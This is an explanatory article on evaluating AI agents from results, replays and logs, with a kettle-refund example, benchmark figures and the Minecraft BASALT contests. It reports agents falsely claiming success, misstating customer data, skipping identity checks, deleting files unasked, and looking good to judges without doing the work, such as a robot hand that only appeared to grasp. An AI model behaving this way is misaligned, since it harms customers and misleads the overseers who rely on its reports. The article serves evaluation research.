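# What evaluators miss when they judge AI agents only from recordings

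## What an evaluator can see of an agent's run

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that plans and acts towards a goal with little human input. It may search the web, edit files, run programs, send messages or spend money, using the result of each action to choose the next, whereas a chatbot answers questions. Evaluators test whether an agent works well and safely by giving it tasks and judging its attempts. They seldom watch it work, and instead judge it afterwards from a finished product, a video or a written record, or by running the agent again. Each of these methods misses something, and evaluators disagree about how much the omissions matter.

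### Agents and runs

Most agents combine a language model, which produces text, with ordinary software that engineers call a scaffold or harness. This software gives the model its instructions, carries out the actions it requests (tool calls) and returns the results. According to Anthropic's guide for engineers, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the scaffold together.

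A run, or trajectory, is everything that happens in one attempt at a task. The model reads its instructions and whatever has happened so far. It may then write some reasoning text, which researchers also call a chain of thought, to work out what to do. It issues an action, and the environment (a website, a database, a command line) returns an observation. The loop repeats until the agent stops or reaches a limit on steps, time or money. Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026), in *AURA-Eval*, write a run as an instruction followed by triples of thought, action and observation. With r for reasoning text, a for an action and o for an observation, a run of n steps on an instruction x is

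τ = (r₁, a₁, o₁), (r₂, a₂, o₂), …, (rₙ, aₙ, oₙ)

In the smart-home example, an agent has to switch off devices. It requests a list of connected devices (an action) and receives the list (an observation). In its next step, it should use the list to leave the refrigerator and the security camera on.

Chance enters at every step. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) gives the usual notation for how an agent picks its next action:

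aₜ₊₁ ~ π(· | x, τₜ)

Here τₜ is the run up to step t, and π is the agent's policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next action given the task and the run so far. The sign ~ means the agent draws its action from those probabilities, so the same agent can produce different runs on the same task. A model that writes reasoning text draws the text first and then the action. The policy covers every situation the agent could meet, but any one run passes through only a few of them.

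### Four kinds of evidence

The result of a run depends only on its final state. If the environment passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, outcome grading computes a score g(sₙ) from the last state and ignores the rest. A flight-booking agent may finish by announcing that it has booked the flight, but Anthropic defines the outcome as whether a reservation actually exists in the database. The score doesn't reflect how the agent reached the final state. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models for the British government, lists this as a weakness of pass rates under the heading "What, but not how". The function g also checks only what its designer built it to check, so damage elsewhere in the environment doesn't affect the score.

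A replay is a video or series of screenshots of the run that a reviewer sees afterwards. It can be written as v(s₀), v(s₁), …, v(sₙ), where v gives what the screen displayed at each moment. A replay preserves the order and pace of events, but usually omits reasoning text, background calls, the contents of unopened files and anything that happened between two frames. In one respect it can be worse evidence than the bare result, because a confirmation page on the screen does not establish that an order went through. WebArena, a set of browser tasks that Anthropic's guide describes, therefore checks the site's own records to confirm the order.

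The log, or transcript, comes closest to τ. It contains the instructions, the tool calls, their outputs and, usually, the reasoning text. In the logs that the UK AI Security Institute describes, each message from the model can hold hidden reasoning, visible commentary and a tool call, and the next message holds the tool's output. But a log omits any change in the environment that no tool reported, and it can also be incomplete about the agent's inputs. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* that reconstructing exactly what the agent saw can take some work, because the instructions come partly from the benchmark (the standard set of tasks), partly from the scaffold and partly from the company that supplies the model.

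Reasoning text is what a model writes to itself before acting, and it may or may not reflect what drives the action. *LongSearchEval* (2026), a framework for testing web-search agents, explicitly excludes the model's unobserved internal states from its logged reasoning field.

Those states are the internals, the numerical activity inside the model as it processes its input. They depend on the agent as well as the run. Given the model's learned parameters θ, the activity at step t is h(θ, x, τₜ₋₁), and a researcher with access to θ can compute it for the recorded input or for a different one. Re-testing belongs with internals because it also requires access to the agent. The evaluator draws new runs from π, perhaps under altered conditions. In one version, Shang and colleagues cut off a recorded run at a decision point, change a single feature of the situation, such as whether anyone reviews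 the action before it takes effect, and have a model write the next thought and action.

This evidence also has gaps. The numbers are unlabeled, and outsiders often can't access them. A re-test shows how the agent behaves in the re-test, which may differ from how it behaves at work. Neither method can establish whether yesterday's customer received the correct refund.

### One refund, several runs

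Suppose an online shop uses an agent to answer customers. The shop's rules let the agent refund up to $100 as a voucher without approval, once it has confirmed the customer's identity. It confirms this by emailing a link to the address on the account and waiting for a click. A customer writes that a $64 kettle arrived cracked.

In a careful run, the agent emails the link, the customer clicks it, and the account's identity field changes to "verified". The agent then looks up the order, issues a $64 voucher and closes the ticket. In a careless run, the agent never sends the email. It writes "verified" into the identity field itself, issues the voucher and closes the ticket. The customer happens to be genuine, so both runs end with the right person holding the voucher, the ticket closed and the identity field set to "verified". An outcome check on those three items passes both runs. The careless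 run is a corrupt success, meaning that it reaches the right final state by breaking the rules. If the customer had been an impostor, the same steps would have given away $64. A stricter check could look for the link in the shop's outgoing mail, but only if its designer had thought to include that step.

Anthropic's guide outlines an evaluation for a refund agent. One part inspects the final state for a resolved ticket and a processed refund. Another requires certain tool calls, including an identity check. Both runs would pass the first part, but only the careful run would pass the second, which a grader can verify only from a log.

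Suppose the shop keeps screen recordings. The agent works in the same console as the human staff, and a reviewer who plays back either run sees the ticket, the customer's page with a green "verified" mark, the voucher form and the closed ticket. The careful agent sent the email through a background call, and the careless agent edited the identity field the same way, so neither action appears on screen. The videos match apart from a pause while the customer found the link, but the logs differ. One log has a call that sends the link and an observation that records the click. The other has a call that overwrites the field, perhaps after a line of reasoning text such as "customer seems to be in a hurry, will mark as verified". Even without that line, a reader who knows the rules can see that the email is missing.

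Logs can also fail to distinguish agents that would behave differently in other situations. Suppose agents A and B both handle the kettle refund carefully and leave identical logs. A emails the link before every refund, while B emails it unless the customer is angry, and this customer was polite. Their policies give the same probabilities at every point the run reached and different ones at points it didn't, so reading the logs more closely doesn't help. To tell the agents apart, an evaluator has to test them with an angry customer or find something in B's internals that responds to anger and suppresses the check.

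Chance produces a milder form of the same problem. An agent that skips the check at random in one run out of ten will leave five clean logs in a row 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). Anthropic runs several trials of each task for this reason.

### Judges and their errors

A judge is a person or an AI model that gives a verdict on a recorded run. An AI judge needs little more than a prompt. The prompt in *AJ-Bench* (2026), a test of AI judges, gives the model the task instruction and the run, with directions to be impartial, look for errors, and write an analysis followed by a verdict of true or false.

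Judges make two sorts of mistake. If "pass" counts as the positive verdict, a false positive is a bad run that the judge passes as good, and a false negative is a good run that the judge fails. Suppose that a judge reviews 1,000 of the shop's refunds, and that the agent broke the rules in 100 of them:

| | Judge passes the run | Judge fails the run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good runs | 855 | 45 (false negatives) | 900 |
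| Bad runs | 30 (false positives) | 70 | 100 |
| Total | 885 | 115 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of bad runs that the judge passes, 30 out of 100, or 30 per cent. The false negative rate is the share of good runs that it fails, 45 out of 900, or 5 per cent. The judge is right 92.5 per cent of the time, but this is only slightly better than a judge who passed every run, who would be right 90 per cent of the time with a false positive rate of 100 per cent. The proportion of bad runs matters too. If this agent broke the rules in one run out of a hundred, a judge with the same error rates would fail about seven good runs for each bad one it caught.

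The labels "positive" and "negative" are conventions, and researchers who study monitoring often swap them by counting an alarm as positive. For example, when Kirgis and colleagues discuss false negatives in a search for deleted databases, they mean deletions that the search missed.

### Long runs and large decisions

A run's length affects which of these kinds of evidence anyone can use. Kirgis and colleagues say that agent loops range from a handful of calls to thousands of steps. Runs on the standard tests are typically shorter. Across the three benchmarks in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), which cover software repair, command-line work and biology, runs average between 10 and 33 steps and reach 200 at most. But a single step can return pages of text. *Divergent Paths* (2026) puts many runs at 100,000 to 500,000 tokens or more, a token being a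 word or part of one. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, 500,000 tokens take about 25 hours to read.

The longest projects are far beyond that. The agent in *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) worked for ten days to reproduce a published research result and turned to a human about two dozen times. Anthropic had dozens of agents write a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, with about six billion tokens of output. By the same rough arithmetic, one person would need about 150 working years to read it all. Nobody had to, because Lean, a program that checks proofs, could verify the finished proof, but no such program exists for checking a customer's refund.

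An evaluator can't tell much from a run's length about where the important moments are. The example run in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) has 98 actions over 22 minutes, and only two changed anything outside the agent. The agent renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person.

Developers act on the verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues note that benchmark scores shape decisions about release, funding and deployment. Before Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos 5.2, the independent evaluator METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR relied mainly on the model's performance in one task and on what Anthropic disclosed in a questionnaire and an interview. Anthropic included the assessment in the document that accompanied the model. A verdict can also stop a release. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model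 After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it would not release its model GPT-6.1 Astra. The company's head of safety systems attributed the decision to poor scores on alignment tests, which examine whether a model acts as its makers intend. Jackson (2026) reports in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that the model was more prone than its predecessors to deceive and to overstep its task.

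### Four views and three questions

Advocates of outcome grading argue that users care about what an agent achieved, and that checking the final state is the most objective test of this and requires the fewest resources. Advocates of replays argue that a reviewer who watches the work unfold will catch misconduct that a score doesn't show. Advocates of logs argue that only the full sequence of instructions, calls, outputs and reasoning text can show how the agent got its result. OpenAI's developer documentation recommends grading such records because they help explain why an agent succeeds or fails. Others argue that any recording is a single sample of behaviour, and that judging the agent requires looking inside it or testing it again.

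How much do human reviewers notice when they watch or read a run? How much do AI judges notice, given that people can read only a small fraction of what agents now produce? And how can an agent come to look better in recordings than it behaves?

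## The case for judging by results, and what results hide

Most benchmarks for AI agents rely on outcome grading. For a coding task, a program runs the project's tests on the agent's code. For a customer-service task, it compares the company's database with a correct copy. Outcome grading has advantages, and its critics mostly want to add to it rather than abandon it.

### Why evaluators grade results

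Outcome grading takes little time or money once someone has written the check. Anthropic describes graders written in code as fast, cheap, objective, reproducible and easy to debug, and recommends these deterministic graders wherever a task allows. They always return the same result for the same final state, so a developer can compare an agent's scores before and after a change. A team can also repeat thousands of tasks after each change, far more than people could review by hand.

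A check of the final state, such as a database query, also ignores the agent's account of its own work. That account is often wrong, but if it sounds confident it might sway a person or an AI model reading the log. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) cites earlier research on τ²-bench, a simulated customer-service test. In the parts of the test where only the agent could change the records, "false success", in which the agent claims to have completed a task it failed, accounted for 45 to 48 per cent of failures.

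Grading the steps can penalize good work. Anthropic's engineers found that tests requiring a particular sequence of tool calls were too brittle, because agents regularly found valid approaches that the designers hadn't anticipated. They advise teams to grade what the agent produced rather than the steps it took. In the kettle example, a test that required the agent to email the link before looking up the order would fail an agent that looked up the order first, although the refund would be just as safe. Kirgis and colleagues, who disagree with this view, sum it up as "a win is a win". On this view, an unforeseen shortcut that works is a sign of capability, and evaluators shouldn't dictate the method.

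However, an outcome check tolerates an unforeseen route only if it leads to a final state that the designer foresaw. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in τ²-bench because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that left the customer better off than the task's designers had planned. Similarly, OpenAI points out that the tests in a pull request (a proposed change to a shared codebase) can be too strict for grading, because programmers wrote them to validate one specific change.

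### From a headline score to a clean score

In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) measured how many of an agent's successes still count as successes once someone also examines its procedure. They used τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, in which a language model plays a customer of an airline or an online retailer. The agent has to follow a written policy while it searches and changes a database, and its score depends largely on whether the database ends up correct. The researchers ran three models as agents, four times on each task, then gave an AI judge the full logs, the policy and the correct answers.

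Their method, procedure-aware evaluation, applies six checks on top of the benchmark's own:

- Policy compliance: the agent's actions followed the rules.
- Policy faithfulness: the agent described the rules correctly.
- Execution consistency: the agent's claims about its actions matched its tool calls.
- Data faithfulness: the prices, dates and other facts it gave matched what the tools had returned.
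- Intent adherence: the agent respected the customer's stated wishes.
- Question fulfilment: the agent answered every direct question or explained why it couldn't.

Each check gives a 1 or a 0, and so does the benchmark's own verdict, U. The gated score multiplies them together:

U′ = U × I(compliance) × I(policy faithfulness) × I(execution) × I(data) × I(intent) × I(questions)

A single zero makes the product zero, so good work on five checks can't compensate for a failure on the sixth.

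Take GPT-5 on the retail tasks. Its headline success rate was 0.79, or 79 passes in every 100 attempts, and its gated rate was 0.58. The other 21 passes were corrupt successes, and 21 out of 79 is about 27 per cent. The same calculation for each model and domain gives:

| Agent | Headline rate | Gated rate | Corrupt share of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% |
| GPT-5, airline | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% |
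| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% |

The gate also changes the ranking. A retailer would prefer Mistral's model to Kimi on headline rates, but Kimi on gated rates. Mistral's model reported data accurately in only 59 per cent of its retail runs, compared with 91 per cent for Kimi. Reliability falls even further under the gate. GPT-5 succeeded on all four attempts at 58 per cent of the retail tasks, but all four attempts were clean on only 24 per cent.

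Two airline runs show what the database check missed. In one, a customer claimed to be a Gold member and asked for compensation for a delayed flight. GPT-5 looked up the account and the tool returned "regular", but the agent then passed the case to a human colleague with a summary calling the customer a Gold member. The run received full marks because the check covered only the lookup and whether the database was unchanged. In the other, Kimi changed a booking correctly but told the customer that an 11 p.m. flight left at 5 p.m. The database contains the right flight but no record of what the agent told the customer.

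The database check could also err in the other direction. A customer with a family emergency wanted to cancel a ticket, which the policy didn't allow. GPT-5 refused and offered a new flight. The customer accepted, but the simulator ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could book. The run passed because the database hadn't changed. The run would have failed if the agent had made the booking, even though the policy allowed it.

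Cao and colleagues checked the gated figures by reading all 131 airline runs that the judge had flagged as corrupt successes, and confirmed about 94 to 95 per cent of them for each model. Few of the flags were therefore false alarms, but this check can't reveal breaches that the judge missed. The judge, GPT-5, was also assessing some of its own runs. A bigger problem is that the gate treats every breach as equally serious. An agent that misstates a baggage allowance gets the same zero as one that pays out money without authority, and the researchers suggest weighting breaches by risk.

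### Formal breaches and serious ones

The weighting matters because the share of corrupt successes depends on which rules an evaluator counts. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, counted nearly all. Their tool, AgentPex, uses a language model to extract every explicit rule from an agent's instructions and then check the log against them. They applied it to 424 runs of τ²-bench by three models. In 48 of 58 runs with a perfect score (83 per cent), Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke at least one rule.

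Many of these breaches were formal. AgentPex recorded 723 breaches across all 140 Claude runs. In 449 of them, the agent wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbade but few customers would care about. In another 11, the agent did arithmetic itself when it should have called a calculator, as when it added $248 and $259 and correctly got $507. Sharma and colleagues concede that a developer might consider this a feature, since it saves time. They also warn that AgentPex can penalise one mistake under two headings, and that a company which raised an alert for every stylistic slip would soon suffer alert fatigue.

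But some of the breaches were serious. In seven instances o4-mini, an OpenAI model, changed an account without confirming the customer's identity, the same fault as in the careless kettle refund. Yet it never combined text with a tool call, and it had the highest overall AgentPex score of the three models, 62.9 out of 100. So a score for procedure can hide a dangerous habit, much as a score for outcomes can. AgentPex wouldn't replace the outcome check either, because one of its main evaluators, which covers rules about the agent's replies, flagged only 48 per cent of the runs that failed τ²-bench, and some database errors don't show up in the conversation.

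*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) uses rules closer to those an employer would enforce. For example, an agent working in a company's web applications must ask before it deletes a customer's record and must not invent a bank account number to complete a form. The paper's measure, Completion under Policy, counts a task only if the agent finishes it without breaking any rule. Three agents built on GPT-4o completed 24.3 per cent of the 375 tasks on average, but only 15.0 per cent under policy, so about 38 per cent of completions broke a rule. Completion under Policy fell from 18.2 per cent on tasks with one rule to 7.1 per cent on tasks with five or more, while the raw completion rate hardly changed.

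A small gap between the two rates can result from incompetence. WebVoyager, the weakest of the three agents, completed 12.8 per cent of the tasks, and 10.3 per cent while following policy. Levy and colleagues attribute the narrow gap to the agent seldom getting far enough into a task for the rules to apply. An agent that improves at its job may therefore break more rules because it has more opportunities.

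Coding agents also go beyond their instructions. *SWE-Misbehavior* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on narrow jobs in real software projects and looked for eleven kinds of misbehaviour. When asked to execute or test a function, Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed in only 0.5 per cent of runs, but it left behind files that nobody had requested in 79 per cent and made unnecessary changes to the computing environment, such as installing packages, in 28 per cent. Leftover test scripts are mostly just untidy, and the benchmark allowed an agent to build a separate test setup when it needed one. Deletions are more worrying. On tasks that involved moving or removing files, the same agent failed in 2 per cent of runs but deleted files without being asked in 12 per cent. The failure rates are less certain than the deletion rate, because they come from an AI judge that agreed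 with human labels on task success only 72 per cent of the time, whereas the deletion rate comes from comparing the files before and after each run.

### When working code isn't good enough

A result can also be worse than its score even if the agent broke no rules. SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known tests of coding agents, contains 500 real problems from open-source projects, and its grader runs software tests on each proposed fix. In practice, a project's maintainers decide whether to merge a fix into the main code. METR (2026) had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 AI-written fixes as they would any others, without telling them whether a person or a model had written each one.

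Maintainers are inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written fixes that the projects had merged years before, and they accepted 68 per cent. METR then divided each model's acceptance rate by this figure. A model with 34 per cent of its fixes accepted, for example, would get an adjusted score of 50 per cent. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24 percentage points below the automated score, and METR concluded that they would reject roughly half of the fixes that had passed the tests.

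Some of the rejected fixes were verbose or ignored the project's style. Others broke unrelated code or didn't solve the original problem. The verbosity and style problems may be easy to fix, but the agents had only one attempt and, unlike a typical human contributor, no chance to respond to comments. METR therefore doesn't present the result as a limit on what the models can do. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and later models may do better.

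The maintainers examined the finished code without seeing how the agents had worked. They checked it more thoroughly than the software tests did, and reached a different verdict. The study is evidence against relying on a narrow check of the result, but a better check of the result might still be enough.

### Would better checks close the gap?

Defenders of outcome grading can accept most of these findings and reply that evaluators should write better final-state checks and test safety separately. They are right that better checks would catch some faults. For example, Do and colleagues detected deleted and unrequested files by comparing the project before and after the run, which is a check of the final state. A more careful designer can check for any fault that shows up in the environment, as the missing email would in the kettle shop's outgoing mail.

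Some faults leave no trace in the outcome. *CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two agents that file the same dispute with a bank. Under Regulation E, an American rule, a bank that requires written confirmation of a spoken complaint must tell the customer so and provide an address. One agent gives this notice and the other doesn't, but the dispute records are identical. In 840 runs by seven models on tasks of this sort, 69 per cent passed the outcome check and 14 per cent passed both the outcome and process checks, so four out of five apparent successes had a procedural fault. The benchmark applies its own encoding of the rules, with no court or regulator involved, and fails a run for a single adverse finding of any severity. The figure is therefore probably best read as a measure of how much outcome checks leave unexamined, not of how much harm the agents would do.

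The final state also doesn't show the order in which an agent took its steps. In *PolicyGuide* (2026), a study of agents that handle telephone-service problems, two researchers set out the steps the company's manual required, in order, including identifying the customer, diagnosing the fault before changing anything, and obtaining consent. A plain agent reached the right result in the right order in 17.5 per cent of runs, and one with step-by-step guidance did so in 56.2 per cent. A developer who looked only at final states couldn't measure that improvement in following the procedure.

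Attempts are also hard to see afterwards. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) includes the example of a coding agent whose repair passes every test and leaves the protected files untouched, although earlier in the run the agent had tried to write to one of them. The benchmark gives a run separate scores for its goal (G), its process (P) and the evidence behind its work (E), and multiplies them into a joint score J. The difference between the headline score and the joint score then divides into two parts:

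G − J = G(1 − P) + GP(1 − E)

The first part covers runs that reached the goal by a forbidden process, such as the attempted write. The second covers runs that followed the rules but lacked evidence, as when an agent submits a working repair without running the tests on it. In both cases G is 1, and closer inspection of the finished code wouldn't lower it.

In one experiment, stricter checks on the final state did little to catch runs that deviated from the required process. *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026) analyses 240 runs, of which 175 ended with the correct figures. When the researchers applied a broader set of seven final-state checks, 164 runs passed, but 151 of those (92 per cent) had still deviated from the process. How much the deviations matter depends on the business, and the number of failed checks overstates the number of mistakes,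 since an average of 6.34 failures per run came from only 2.65 underlying errors.

A designer could go further and have the environment store every message, request and refusal, so that the final state included the whole history. An evaluator checking that state could catch anything in the history, but would then be grading a log.

Evaluators can grade an agent's process and still get fast, repeatable results. Vasudevan and colleagues built 47 simulated cases in which an agent helps a patient obtain care, such as a new walker that an insurer has to pay for. As the agent takes each action, ordinary software checks whether it has permission, whether it has evidence for the facts it relies on, and whether the case prohibits the action. No AI judge contributes to the grade. Across 14 recent models, 921 runs achieved every required outcome, but 254 of them (28 per cent) broke a rule on the way.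 Claude Opus 5 led on outcomes with 81.6 per cent, compared with 66.0 per cent for Grok 4.6, but the two tied at 52.5 per cent once the rules counted. Few people would call these breaches mere technicalities, since in 164 of the 254 runs the agent lacked a necessary permission, most often the patient's consent.

The design also avoids much of the brittleness that Anthropic objects to in tests. An agent can take any route, provided that it has permission and evidence at each point, so an unforeseen method can still pass. Writing the rules down takes work, however. Expert patient advocates had to review every case, and the researchers left 134 rules of conduct out of the grade because applying them required judgment. Where rules of that kind matter, an AI judge is the inexpensive option. AgentPex costs about two cents and takes a little over two minutes per run, which is more than a database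 query but still practical.

Separate safety tests, the second half of the reply, would help with dangers that seldom arise in routine tasks. But a safety test that inspected only the final state would pass the careless kettle refund, just as the ordinary test did. Levy and colleagues avoid this by basing many of their checks on the sequence of actions, for instance to confirm that the agent asked before it deleted anything. Their results also suggest that testing one rule at a time would overstate how well an agent complies when its work requires following several at once.

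Kirgis and colleagues add that the separation is based on a misunderstanding of benchmarks, which are meant to predict how an agent will behave in use. Whether an agent would still succeed if the task changed slightly depends on how it succeeded the first time. A safety test also covers only its own runs, so the shop needs a record of the agent's actions to find out which of last week's refunds went out without an identity check.

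## The case for judging by watching replays

A program can check that a refund reached the right account, but nobody knows how to write a similar check for whether a waterfall is beautiful or a new house suits its village. Advocates of replays start from tasks like these, which most people could judge after a short look. If people can recognise success on sight, an evaluator can record the agent at work, show the recording to several of them and count their verdicts.

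One large trial of this idea took place in the video game Minecraft in 2021 and 2022. The agents were from an earlier generation, trained mostly to imitate human players, so their scores are outdated. But the organisers published unusually full details of how they collected and used human judgments.

### Waterfalls and village houses

The MineRL BASALT (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks) competitions set four tasks. An agent had to find a cave, build a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it, pen a pair of farm animals beside a village house, or build a new house in the village's style without harming the village. The agent received a paragraph of English instructions and no score.

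For *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) left out the score that game-playing agents usually learn to maximise, because such a score can be a poor measure of what the designer wants. In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, for example, an agent learned to circle forever collecting bonus points and never finish the race. The organisers chose tasks for which they expected any such score to fail. They concluded that they needed human judges, because any other measure would probably require a formal definition, which the tasks lacked.

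Judging by eye also simplified the rules. Any method of doing the task counted as progress, and entrants in the first contest asked the organisers hardly any questions about what the rules allowed.

### From paired videos to a score

*Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) describes the second contest, which 63 teams entered. The organisers recorded every agent playing in the same fixed set of Minecraft worlds. A judge then watched side-by-side videos of two agents attempting the same task from the same starting point, and chose the better agent or declared a draw. The judge also had to answer several specific questions, such as which player took the better picture, and justify the overall choice in at least 100 characters.

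The organisers recruited judges on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They accepted only workers who had long, nearly perfect records and had passed a quiz about Minecraft. They also read the justifications and removed 417 answers that looked careless, such as duplicates and irrelevant text. That left 3,049 comparisons by 65 workers.

The organisers later released these comparisons publicly. *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), the paper that accompanied the release, reports that the judging took 273 hours, or a little over five minutes per comparison, and cost just under $15,000. The organisers had expected each comparison to take 15 minutes and paid a flat $3.75, so faster judges earned more per hour. For the house-building task, each of the two videos could last up to 12 minutes, but judges spent an average of about six and a quarter minutes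 on the whole comparison, including the written answer. When the videos were close to 12 minutes long, judges must have skipped through them.

To turn these choices into scores, the organisers used TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft developed for online games. TrueSkill represents an agent's skill as a bell curve with a mean μ, the current best estimate, and a standard deviation σ, which measures the uncertainty of that estimate. If agent A beats agent B, and draws are ignored for simplicity, the means change like this:

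μ_A becomes μ_A + (σ_A² / c) × v(t)

μ_B becomes μ_B − (σ_B² / c) × v(t)

Here t = (μ_A − μ_B) / c and c² = σ_A² + σ_B² + 2β², where β allows for luck in a single match. The function v(t) is the height of the standard bell curve at t divided by the area under the curve to the left of t. It is large when the result is a surprise and close to zero when a strong favourite wins.

On the usual scale, a newcomer starts with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 8.3, and β is 4.2. If it beats an established agent with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 2, the newcomer gains 5.3 points. The established agent loses only 0.3, because its rating is already based on plenty of evidence. Beating an established agent rated 35 would earn the newcomer about 10 points, and beating one rated 15 would earn it about 2. A draw moves the two means closer together, or leaves them unchanged if they were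 already equal. The organisers chose each new pairing to reduce the remaining uncertainty as much as possible.

They then put the four tasks on a common scale. For each task they took an agent's mean rating x, subtracted the average m of all the agents' ratings, and divided by the spread s of those ratings:

score = (x − m) / max(s, 1)

The lower limit of 1 stops trivial differences from growing into large ones when all the agents behave alike. An agent's final score was its average over the four tasks. The second contest included two expert human players and an agent that acted at random, for comparison:

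| Player | Cave | Waterfall | Animal pen | House | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human | 2.52 | 2.42 | 2.46 | 2.34 | 2.43 |
| First human | 1.94 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 2.28 | 2.17 |
| GoUp (first place) | 0.31 | 1.21 | 0.28 | 1.11 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second place) | 0.56 | −0.10 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| Organisers' baseline | −0.43 | −0.23 | −0.19 | −0.42 | −0.32 |
| Random actions | −1.80 | −1.29 | −1.14 | −1.16 | −1.35 |

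The judges correctly put the experts far ahead and the random agent last. Their rankings of similar agents were much less reliable. In the 2021 contest, the top three teams averaged 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, thought it plausible that a second round of judging would have ranked those three differently. They also point out that the scores only rank an agent within one group of competitors. A score of 0.7 in one year can't be compared with 0.7 in the next, and neither shows how often the agent completed the task.

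The judges were also indecisive, declaring a draw in 80 per cent of comparisons in 2021. In 2022 the share ranged from 28 per cent for caves to 44 per cent for animal pens. Milani and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the setup works, but they acknowledge that they had also replaced a small group of hired contractors with Mechanical Turk workers, who may have been more willing to pick a side. The agents had also improved, and the pairings now included human experts and a random agent, which are easy to tell from the rest. It is therefore unclear how much of the drop came from better judging.

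### What the judges saw

The specific questions are the best evidence that watching a run can reveal something a pass-or-fail check would miss. GoUp's agent created waterfalls at a rate closer to the human players' than the other programs did, so a check for running water would have rated it highly. But the judges also compared where each player built its waterfall, how efficiently it moved and how good its picture was, and GoUp's agent did much worse than the humans on all three. For caves, the judges gave the agent credit for searching in sensible places even though it often failed to find one. Milani and colleagues infer that it probably had trouble recognising a cave when it saw one, so a developer would know to work on recognition.

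Asking separate questions also guards against a misleading answer to any one of them. On the house and pen tasks, judges noted whether a player had harmed the village. An agent that presses keys at random can do well on that question because it does so little. The *BEDD* paper therefore recommends checking that a random agent scores poorly on everything except avoiding harm.

Judges may also have rewarded agents for looking competent. One judge preferred a player that hadn't finished the waterfall task because "at least they seemed to know how to navigate and move around". Another marked down a player that "did nothing and still behaved like a bot". The judges had to say which player seemed more human, and no program outscored the human players on this or any other question. In 2021 KAIROS, the team that won overall, also won a separate prize for the most human-like behaviour.

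This doesn't show that judges chose winners because those players looked human. Skilled players tend to look more human than unskilled ones, so judges would often pick the same player on both questions even if appearance had no influence. The *BEDD* paper reports each question separately and doesn't say how often the overall winner was also the more human-like player. Separating the effects of skill and appearance would require agents that complete the task in an obviously mechanical way, and others that look human but fail.

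### How the winners won

The competitions aimed to encourage agents that learn from human feedback, such as demonstrations or people's stated preferences. The team GoUp won the 2022 contest largely by other means. Its members labelled thousands of images by hand to train software that recognised caves, animals and flat ground, and wrote fixed sequences of actions for building pillars, walls and doors. The rules allowed this. A judge who watched the agent build a house on video could not tell whether it had learned to build or was following a script.

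Someone who only wants a house may not care where the agent's ability came from, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to know whether the agent could build a different sort of house, or anything else. Neither a replay nor a final score shows where the ability came from, since each records only one performance.

Milani and colleagues acknowledge that in contests of this kind there is usually some way to rank high without meaningfully following the organisers' intent. KAIROS, the 2021 winner, returned in 2022 with an agent that learned from people's preferences between videos, as the organisers had hoped. It scored −0.36, slightly below the baseline the organisers had supplied. One of the contest's advisers, who read a description of each method as well as watching a video, still awarded it a research prize.

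In the original proposal, Shah and colleagues anticipated that judges might give weight to the wrong features. They didn't consider this a serious problem for a competition, because entrants should be trying to please the judges, whatever the organisers might prefer. But they added that in real applications someone would have to check that the judges' verdicts matched real-world value. An agent trained on viewers' ratings is, like an entrant, rewarded for pleasing its judges, and what pleases them may be an illusion. One robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that it only appeared to grasp it.

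### Recordings against live tests

A Minecraft agent builds its waterfall alone, but many other agents work with people, who interrupt, change their minds and get in the way. Evaluators who see only a recording might misjudge how well an agent copes with such behaviour. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, twice compared recorded and live tests in a simulated playroom full of toys and furniture. In each exercise, one player, the setter, asks a question or gives an instruction, such as to put a white toy robot on the bed, and another, the solver, responds.

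The first study, *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), replayed the human setter's words and movements from sessions between two people and put an agent in the solver's place. Human raters watched the recordings and could skip backwards and forwards. They marked each episode as a success or failure and, for successes, the moment the agent first did what the setter wanted. This was fast enough to collect roughly 10,000 ratings for each agent. For the live test, people played the setter in real time and made up their own instructions.

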